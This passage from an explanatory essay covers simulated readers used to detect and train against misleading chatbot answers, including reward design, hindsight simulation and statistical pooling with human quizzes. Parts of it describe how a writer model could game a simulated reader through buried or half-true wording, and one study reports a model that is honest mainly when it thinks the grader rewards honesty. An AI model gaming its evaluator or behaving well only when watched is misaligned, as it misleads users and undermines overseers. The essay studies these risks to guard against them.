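| Correlation between confidence ratings | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Agreement on whether the answer was correct (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The figures for two people come from only 5% of the sample, or about 50 questions.

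The task also differed from a reader quiz. People could see the true answer and were told to interpret the text literally. They reported how confident the paragraph would make a reader in its leading answer, and whether that answer was right. The test shows that careful people can extract roughly the same confidence from a paragraph as a model does, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary reader would believe after reading it.

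### Why a stated percentage is an easy case

Band and colleagues told both human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew. This made sense because they were interested in people who rely heavily on the model. It also keeps a simulated reader from using what it has memorized about the supplement trial. But the rosy answer misleads readers through assumptions they already hold, such as that a pill works if people improve while taking it, so a reader who truly set these aside would not be misled.

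The paragraphs also gave readers the information the question asked for. If a chatbot writes "I estimate a 10% chance that the supplement beats a placebo", almost anyone can report 10%. The rosy answer contains no such number and no hint that one is missing. Band and colleagues note that many of their model's confidence statements were fairly unambiguous, and they leave open how well models and people agree on vaguer wording.

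Their method would still penalize the rosy answer if somebody had written the placebo question. The substitute reader would find no mention of the true answer and give it a probability of zero, which the training code raised to 0.0001 to keep the logarithm finite. The reward would be −9.2, and the writer would quickly learn to mention the placebo result.

The trained model might not learn to mention the placebo result where people will notice it. A simulated reader that searches the text for possible answers needs only the phrase "placebo-adjusted difference: 0 minutes", in brackets at the end of a long answer. Many people will have stopped reading by then, and some of the rest won't know what the phrase means. The simulated reader's false-belief rate would fall to almost zero while the rate among people hardly changed.

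Band and colleagues made each prompt from the quiz question, so the writer could also see from the prompt what the quiz would cover. But someone who asks whether a supplement works doesn't mention placebos, so the writer would have to learn without that hint that comparing it with a placebo matters.

### Penalizing a simulated listener's false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters directly on a score for false beliefs, the belief misalignment measure. The model played a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house and knows five facts about it, such as that it has a garage but no backyard. A language model also played the buyer, and another copy of that model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the five facts from the conversation. The training included a penalty for moving those beliefs away from the truth.

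| Seller | Belief misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version of the model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning against the score | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning cut the score by 78%, but it also cut the seller's success by about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice. Some loss is to be expected, since a buyer who wants a backyard has no reason to view this house once the seller is honest about it. The filtered version halved the score with almost no loss of success.

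To check the belief misalignment score, 20 people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the score, the highest of the five measures tested. This supports using the score to measure conversations like those 60. It doesn't show that the trained seller would mislead people less, because its conversations may differ after training to lower the score. Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that their measures may miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity, and a seller trained to lower the score could learn to use more of both.

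### Letting the simulated customer see the outcome

A simulated customer can also judge an answer after learning its outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping chatbots. Llama 3.1 70B played a customer who had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbots. The customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and said which store had served it better. It judged the stores immediately under one training method, but under the other it first learned whether the product met its requirement.

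In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have 8K resolution, and the resolution of B ($1,010) is unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate judgments recommended B as the cheapest 8K set, while the one trained with hindsight recommended C. They score a purchase that fails the requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Buying B therefore scores −1, buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

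As training on immediate judgments went on, simulated customers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, half with each, in ten shopping scenarios:

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Purchase score | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
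| Judgments with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that training on a simulated person's reactions can help real people. It also shows that a rating may reveal little, since people liked the two chatbots equally well until they learned what they had bought.

The simulated customer matched people well in this setting. In a separate test of ten scenarios with 30 people each, the model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulator that matched the majority's store preference in only 74% of scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of matching it in all ten.

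The outcome shown to the customer has the same role as a quiz's answer key. It depends on the product's real features, so the chatbot can't improve it with better wording. When a chatbot states outright that a television has 8K resolution, a simulated customer treats the claim as true, just as a person does. But if the chatbot only hints at it, in a way that misleads people but not the simulated customer, the simulated customer won't buy the television and will never report a bad outcome.

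### Filtering instead of rewarding

Soós and colleagues used simulated readers' scores more cautiously, to select training articles. A language model wrote several news articles about each of 2,747 scientific abstracts, and the researchers kept the articles that taught simulated readers something. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on this selection.

On 300 new abstracts, the fraction of quiz questions that simulated readers answered correctly rose by 0.149 after they read articles from a model trained without the filter. The gain was 0.156 when the filter removed only articles that left simulated readers worse off, and 0.168 when it kept only those with a positive gain. On a six-question quiz, the difference between 0.149 and 0.168 is about one more correct answer for every nine readers. Some of this improvement could reflect quirks of the simulator, because the same simulator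 chose the articles and graded the results.

The small gain among human readers came from comparing the filtered model with the revising system. The two differed in more than the filter, so the gain supports the training method as a whole. To measure the filter's contribution, the researchers would have had to give people articles from the unfiltered model too.

One example suggests that filtering can help with omissions. A paper on Yellowstone reported that its volcanoes had produced two kinds of rock and nothing in between. A baseline article described both kinds but didn't mention that there was nothing in between, while the fine-tuned model's article did. A missing placebo effect is a similar negative finding, but filtering can help with it only if the quiz asks about it.

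Soós and colleagues left direct reinforcement learning to future work. They expect it could bring larger gains but also more overfitting to the simulator's quirks. They also warn that a writing model rewarded for knowledge gain might produce articles that are easy to answer questions from but have less nuance and scientific caution.

### What hard optimization could do

Filtering is safer than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among articles that a model already writes. Suppose that one article in 10,000 contains a trick of wording that scores well with the simulator but misleads people. With eight candidates for each of 2,747 abstracts, about two articles would contain the trick, too few to teach the model much. In a reinforcement learning run of 768,000 paragraphs, the trick would appear about 77 times at that rate, and the rate would rise because each success makes the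 model more likely to repeat the trick.

A model can be rewarded for some half-truths without tricking the simulated reader. If the simulated reader sees through a half-truth that misleads people, its answers do little to discourage it, and any other reward that favors the half-truth can determine what the model learns. Suppose a developer adds the log score to the score of a preference reward model, which puts the rosy answer 0.53 ahead of the full one, as in the invented example of 63 votes to 37. People typically give the truth a probability of 20% after the rosy answer and 90% after the full one, so their log score favors the full answer by 1.50, enough to outweigh the preference score. A simulated reader that suspects a missing placebo group gives 90% and 97%, a difference of only 0.07 in log score, so the rosy answer earns the higher total reward.

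| Who takes the quiz | Log score, rosy answer | Log score, full answer | Winner once preferences are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.61 | −0.11 | Full answer, by 0.97 |
| Suspicious simulated reader | −0.11 | −0.03 | Rosy answer, by 0.46 |

Quiz scores are higher for the full answer with both kinds of reader. But the simulated reader's margin is so small that the preference score outweighs it, and training then makes the model's answers rosier. The developer could give the quiz more weight, but changing the outcome in this example would take about seven times as much, which would amplify the effect of any flaw in the simulator by the same factor.

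Another safeguard is to tie the reward to something the reader can't affect. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes a model that predicts which of two images is better and explains its reasoning to a second model, the listener. The first model receives a reward of 0.5 for a correct prediction and up to 0.25 more if its reasoning raises the probability the listener assigns to the correct image above 50%, so convincing the listener adds at most half as much reward as being right. A developer could similarly combine quiz scores with a direct check for facts the answer left out.

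Band and colleagues took two precautions against over-optimization, in which a model's score keeps rising without the model getting any better at the real task. They penalized the writer for text that the model would have been unlikely to produce before the reward training, which limits how strange its paragraphs can become. They also took the five saved versions that scored best with the substitute reader, tested them with Claude, and kept the one with the lowest calibration error.

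The second precaution works only to the extent that Claude and the small substitute have different weaknesses. Claude can catch paragraphs that exploit a flaw in the substitute, but the substitute learned from Claude's forecasts, so it probably shares some of Claude's flaws. Only people can reveal a misunderstanding that no model has, so a developer could quiz people on several saved versions of the writer and compare their false-belief rate with the simulated one. If the simulated rate keeps falling while the human rate levels off or rises, training has gone on too long. Quizzing a few hundred readers per version would cost little compared with a training run.

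These human quizzes should use the kind of prompt real users send, because a model may behave differently when it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports tests on one model from early in reinforcement learning and one from late in it. The researchers taught each model either that its grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. The early model behaved much the same either way, but the later one's behavior depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. When the later model believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promises only 9% of the time. The researchers warn that this honesty probably wouldn't last if the model realized nobody was monitoring it. A writer trained on quizzes could likewise learn to mention the placebo group only when a prompt looks like one from training.

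## How many human readers can a simulated reader replace?

On opinion polls, a language model's prediction is about as accurate as a survey of 6 to 49 people, depending on the model and the questions. A simulated reader taking a quiz may replace far fewer people, and a developer can find out how many only by quizzing some people as well.

### Counting a simulator in people

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure a simulator's accuracy in people. Its worth in respondents, $r$, is the number of randomly chosen people whose average answer would be as accurate as the simulator's prediction:

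$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of one person's answer and $G$ is the simulator's mean squared error, both averaged over a set of questions. The average answer of $n$ random people has squared error $V/n$, so $r = V/G$ people would do as well as the simulator.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of readers hold a false belief. If the true share is near 50%, one reader's response has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the simulator has typically missed such shares by about 16 points, its squared error is about 0.025, and it is worth 0.25/0.025 = 10 people. (Bang and colleagues add up the errors over all answer options. With two options this doubles both $V$ and $G$, so $r$ stays the same.)

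Now the developer quizzes 20 people about the rosy answer, and 13 of them (65%) hold the false belief. The simulator predicts 35%. The best way to combine the two is to count the simulator as ten more people:

$$\frac{20 \times 65\% + 10 \times 35\%}{20 + 10} = 55\%$$

The combined estimate is as accurate, on average, as a quiz of 30 people. Its squared error has two parts, $nV$ from the people and $r^2G = rV$ from the simulator, divided by the square of the total weight:

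$$\frac{nV + rV}{(n+r)^2} = \frac{V}{n+r}$$

In this example the typical error falls from 11 points with 20 people to 9 points with the simulator added.

The developer doesn't need to know $r$ exactly. Any weight up to twice the simulator's true worth gives a smaller squared error than ignoring the simulator, and a weight of three times its true worth gives an error at most 12.5% larger than ignoring it. Bang and colleagues estimated each simulator's worth from one group of surveys and used that estimate on another group. The estimates were sometimes far off, but pooling simulated and human answers beat using people alone in all 128 cases.

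A simulator replaces a fixed number of people, so it helps most when the developer needs only a rough estimate. If it replaced 23 people, a developer who wanted a ten-point margin would need 58 readers instead of 81. For a five-point margin, the developer would still need 300 readers instead of 323.

### What sixteen models were worth

Bang and colleagues gave 16 models from six developers a description of a population and asked what percentage would choose each option. They used 961 questions from seven older survey programs, plus 250 from polls that began after the developers had trained the models:

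| Source of the prediction | Worth on older surveys | Worth on new polls |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share for every option | 4 people | 5 people |
| Weakest model | 6 | 7 |
| Strongest model (Claude Fable 5.2) | 23 | 49 |
| Best combination of all 16 | 25 | 50 |

On the older surveys, another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10 people, more than any of the five open models.

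Some of the older results may come from models memorizing the survey data. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on each of the other six programs. Memorization is much less likely with the new polls. Their figures are higher mainly because most of the polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better.

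The model also makes large errors that the averages don't show. On three questions out of four, the strongest model did better than 23 people would, but half of its total squared error came from its worst tenth of questions. That tenth matters to a developer looking for misleading answers, because an answer that misleads people in a way the model doesn't predict would probably fall there.

Asking a model to play 16 individual respondents was no more accurate overall than asking it for the percentages directly. But Acquaye and colleagues found that direct estimates of students' math scores were almost useless, so a developer should test both methods on quizzes.

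Bang and colleagues also tested 12 simulators on people's preferences among four responses to a prompt, which are close to the usual training labels. Each simulator was equivalent to between 5 and 14 annotators.

### Why more simulators barely help

If simulators made unrelated errors, their worths would add up. The 16 models would then have been worth 207 people together on the older surveys, instead of 25. They fell so far short because they tend to make the same mistakes. For two equally good simulators whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the best combination multiplies the worth of one by

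$$\frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

Two simulators that can each replace 20 human readers can together replace 40 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 22 if the correlation is 0.8. In practice, adding a second model to the stronger one raised the number of readers replaced by a median of 2.7%, while running the same model twice raised it by 1–3%.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. When the strongest model's estimate of a percentage was off by more than five points, the second-strongest model's estimate was off in the same direction 93% of the time. If two simulated readers built on different companies' models both rate the rosy answer harmless, they may have missed the same implication.

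### Real answers in the prompt

Real survey results helped much more than extra models. Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from weekly American polls:

| What they added to the strongest model | Worth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2 people |
| Predictions from 12 other models | 32.7 |
| Real results for 3 other questions in the same survey | 38.5 |
| Real results for 10 other questions | 45.3 |
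| Real results for half the survey, about 29 questions | 50.5 |

Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped. Results from closely related questions helped most. With ratings of several politicians on the same scale, for example, the number of people the strongest models could replace rose more than fivefold. The real results don't have to be very precise. Samples of 100 people kept at least 79% of the gain in the six models tested.

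Related questions help because a model tends to make similar errors on them. If the developer knows the true result for one question, they can add the difference the simulator predicts between that question and the next, which cancels the error the two share. When the errors are equally large and have a correlation of $\rho$, this multiplies the simulator's worth by

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}$$

At a correlation of 0.8 the worth rises 2.5 times, but below 0.5 the adjustment does harm.

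Adjusting a simulator's predictions with human quiz results can make them better or worse. Suppose people's false-belief rate after the rosy answer is 58%, while a simulator predicts 40% for that answer and 34% for a reworded version. Subtracting the predicted 6-point difference from the human rate gives 52% for the reworded version, which is sensible if the simulator underestimates both rates by about the same amount. But if another simulator predicts 4% for the rosy answer and 1% for the full one, the same adjustment gives the full answer a rate of 55%, even if the true rate is 10%. The method suits small variations on an answer that people have already read, not answers that mislead to very different degrees.

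The gains were even larger for subgroups. When the prompt included the result for the whole population, the strongest model's predictions for groups such as women or younger voters were worth 163 members of the group, up from 27 without it. A developer who has quizzed a general sample might use a simulator this way to estimate how the false-belief rate differs by age or education.

Asking people the question itself was still better than asking them related ones. With an average of 50 interviews per question, putting every question to 50 people and pooling the results with the strongest model was equivalent to asking 81 people. Putting half the questions to 100 people and using their answers to predict the rest was equivalent to asking 72. For quizzes, this suggests having a few people read every answer rather than many people read half, at least when there are few enough answers to cover.

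### Counting in another way

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, start from the danger that simulated responses are too easy to collect. Suppose 58% of human readers hold a false belief, but only 40% of simulated readers do. With 10 simulated readers, the 95% interval is about 40% plus or minus 30 points, which includes the human rate. With 1,000, the margin shrinks to 3 points, so the interval looks precise but excludes the human rate. It stops including 58% at about 29 simulated readers.

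Huang and colleagues use many questions with known human results to find the largest number of simulated responses for which the intervals still include the human result about as often as they should. They then adjust this number because they made the intervals wider than usual. The adjusted number estimates how many people the model effectively represents.

On opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of the eight models tested, representing about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, no model represented more than about 20 students. The mathematics questions are closer to a reader quiz because they have right answers, but the students' mistakes didn't come from reading something misleading.

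The two counts are not interchangeable. Bang and colleagues applied a formula from Huang and colleagues to their own older surveys and got between about 0.6 and 1.9 times the count from their own method, depending on how many questions the intervals had to cover. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order, so they are more useful for choosing a simulator than for deciding exactly how many people it can replace.

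### From polls to quizzes

Results on opinion polls may overstate how well simulators can predict reader quizzes, because the internet has plenty of data on people's political views but none on how many readers miss a placebo group in a new answer. Simulated readers also tend to be too accurate, which lowers their predicted false-belief rates.

The simulator that predicts 4% for the rosy answer and 1% for the full answer, when the true rates are 58% and 10%, replaces only 1.1 human readers. Averaged over the two answers, the variance of one person's response is 0.167 and the simulator's squared error is 0.150. The simulator can still help choose between the answers because it ranks them correctly.

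Comprehension tests also suggest that a simulated reader can replace only a few people. After tuning, the simulated reader built by Soós and colleagues was off by an average of 33 percentage points when estimating the share of students who answered a question correctly. Since the variance of a yes/no outcome can't exceed 0.25, that simulator could replace at most two or three students on this measure. It used a small, older model, and current models may do better.

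None of these numbers measures false beliefs caused by misleading answers. To measure them, a developer could quiz roughly 100 people on each of 20 or 30 varied answers and compare the results with the simulator's predictions. Unless the developer subtracts the sampling error in the human results, the simulator will look less accurate than it is.

### Correcting a simulator with a random sample

Pooling can bias the average false-belief rate over many answers, which a developer might use to compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose a simulator predicts rates that are always 18 points too low. If it counts as 10 people alongside 20 real ones, every pooled estimate is about 6 points too low, and averaging over 1,000 answers doesn't remove the error.

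The developer can correct for the simulator's error by measuring it on a sample of answers. For example, simulated readers take the quiz on all 1,000 answers, and their average false-belief rate is 12%. People take it on 100 of those answers, chosen at random. On those 100, the rate is 31% among people and 13% among simulated readers. The developer adds the 18-point difference to 12% and estimates that the rate among people would be 30% across all 1,000 answers.

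The corrected estimate is unbiased, however bad the simulator is, because the 100 answers are a random sample. The simulator's average error on them is the same as on all 1,000, apart from chance. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used this idea to cut the cost of human ratings, and statisticians have since developed it under the name prediction-powered inference.

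### What the correction saves

The saving depends on how well the simulator's scores track the human ones. Let $y$ be the human score for an answer and $s$ the simulated score. Instead of subtracting the whole simulated score, the developer can multiply it by a number $\lambda$, so that a poor simulator has less influence:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar{s}_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}}(y - \lambda s)$$

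If simulation is free, the developer can run it on so many answers that the first term has almost no sampling error. The variance then comes from the $n$ checked answers:

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y,s) + \lambda^2\sigma_s^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(y,s)/\sigma_s^2$. Substituting that value, and writing $\rho$ for the correlation between $y$ and $s$, gives

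$$\frac{\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

At best, then, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, and the developer can cut the number of answers checked by the same fraction without losing accuracy. A correlation of 0.26 cuts the human work by 7%, 0.5 cuts it by 25%, and 0.8 cuts it by 64%. Cutting the work in half requires a correlation of about 0.71.

Quiz responses make high correlations hard to reach, because one reader's "yes" or "no" is a very noisy measure of an answer's false-belief rate. Chaganty and colleagues therefore separate the variance between answers, $\sigma_b^2$, from the variance between readers of the same answer, $\sigma_w^2$. If $\rho$ is now the simulator's correlation with the answers' true rates, the variance with one reader per answer is

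$$\frac{\sigma_b^2(1-\rho^2) + \sigma_w^2}{n}$$

The simulator can reduce only the variance between answers, $\sigma_b^2$, and not the variance between readers of the same answer, $\sigma_w^2$. If the average false-belief rate is 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between answers, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.04 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.17. With one reader per checked answer, a simulator with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the number of readers needed by only 12%, and a perfect one reduces it by 19%. With 27 readers per checked answer, the simulator with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number of checks by 55%, but each check would cost 27 times as much.

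Human readers are still needed even if the correlation is perfect, because a simulator could rank every answer correctly and still estimate every rate 20 points too low.

### Savings in practice

Chaganty and colleagues tested the correction on about 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers, and it saved only 7–13% of the human ratings. The savings were small partly because the automatic scores, which mostly counted shared words, tracked human judgments poorly. Disagreement among the raters also limited the savings. The researchers estimate that the same scores would have saved 30–41% without this noise.

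In the same study, asking people to correct a summary instead of rating its overall quality cut their disagreement, relative to the real differences between summaries, to about a third of what it had been. It also raised the price from about 15 cents to 40 cents per summary.

Language models are better judges than word counts, but often not good enough to replace many human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choice between two chatbot responses 68% of the time. If people and the model each chose either response about half the time, the correlation between their choices is about 0.37, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by 13%.

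Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) report a much larger saving in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*. By combining human and automatic ratings, they needed about half the usual number of human ratings to reach the same conclusion as a fully human evaluation in 95% of cases. Part of the saving may come from their procedure, which stops collecting ratings on a pair of systems once one is clearly better.

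The correction is valuable even when it saves little human annotation, because uncorrected scores can be badly wrong. Gao, Sicilia and Shi compared machine translation systems using one language-model judge in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). Intervals based on the judge alone were very narrow but included the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals included it about 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone. With few human scores, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives, so Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test instead.

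A simpler method gives most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted items into ten groups by automatic score and had people label a random sample from each group, with larger groups sampled proportionally more. They averaged the human labels, weighting each group by its size. Adding a correction reduced the squared error by only another 1–5%.

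The developer could also assign more people to the groups where the simulator is least reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends more human ratings for the kinds of item a model predicts poorly. But Liu and colleagues found that this can backfire when people are assigned according to the simulator's own confidence, because human judgments sometimes differ widely even where its scores are confident. A simulator that is not misled by the rosy answer would predict with high confidence that the answer misleads nobody, so few people would be assigned to read it.

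*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier human responses. A developer who uses the latest quiz results to pick the next answers to check needs one of the newer methods that allow for this.

### A budget for the supplement

Suppose a developer has 1,000 different chatbot answers about the sleep supplement and $1,000 to spend. Some state outright that the supplement works, some leave out the placebo group like the rosy answer, and the rest give the full result. The developer doesn't know how many there are of each, or what people would believe after reading them:

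| Kind of answer | Number | False-belief rate, simulated readers | False-belief rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says outright that the supplement works | 100 | 60% | 70% |
| Leaves out the placebo group | 200 | 4% | 58% |
| Gives the full result | 700 | 1% | 10% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 7.5% | 25.6% |

Quizzing 30 people on every answer would cost $33,000. The developer instead has 30 simulated readers take the quiz on each answer and flags any with a simulated false-belief rate above 20%. This catches the 100 answers that make the false claim outright.

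If people check only the flagged answers, the simulator looks accurate, since its predicted rate of 60% is only ten points below people's rate of 70%. Using people's rate for the flagged answers and the simulated rates for the rest, the developer would estimate an overall rate of 8.5%. The true rate is three times as high, and nearly three quarters of the false beliefs come from answers that nobody checked. Adding ten points to every simulated rate would raise the estimate to only 17.5%.

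Checking flagged answers can reveal false alarms but never misses, because an answer that the simulator misses doesn't get a flag. The developer therefore also needs a random sample of the other 900:

| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two shared questions, with pilot and control readers | $193 |
| 30,000 simulated readings, at an assumed tenth of a cent each | $30 |
| One person for each of the 100 flagged answers | $110 |
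| One person for each of 300 answers drawn at random from the other 900 | $330 |
| Total | $663 |

Of the 300 people who read unflagged answers, about 62 will give the false response. The rate in this group is therefore about 21%, where the simulator predicted less than 2%. Weighting the two groups by size gives the overall rate:

$$0.1 \times 70\% + 0.9 \times 20.7\% = 25.6\%$$

The margin of error is about four points. Quizzing 400 people on randomly chosen answers, without the simulator, would give almost the same margin, so the simulator hardly helps measure the average, though it does find 100 of the worst answers for $30.

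The random sample can also help show what the simulator misses. About 39 of the 62 false responses will come from answers that leave out the placebo group, though such answers make up less than a quarter of the sample. A developer who reads the 62 answers should notice the pattern.

The remaining $337 is enough to pay for quizzing 30 people on each of ten more answers, several of them without the placebo group. The developer could put the results for five of these answers in the simulator's prompt, as Bang and colleagues did with poll results, and use the other five to test whether its predictions have improved.
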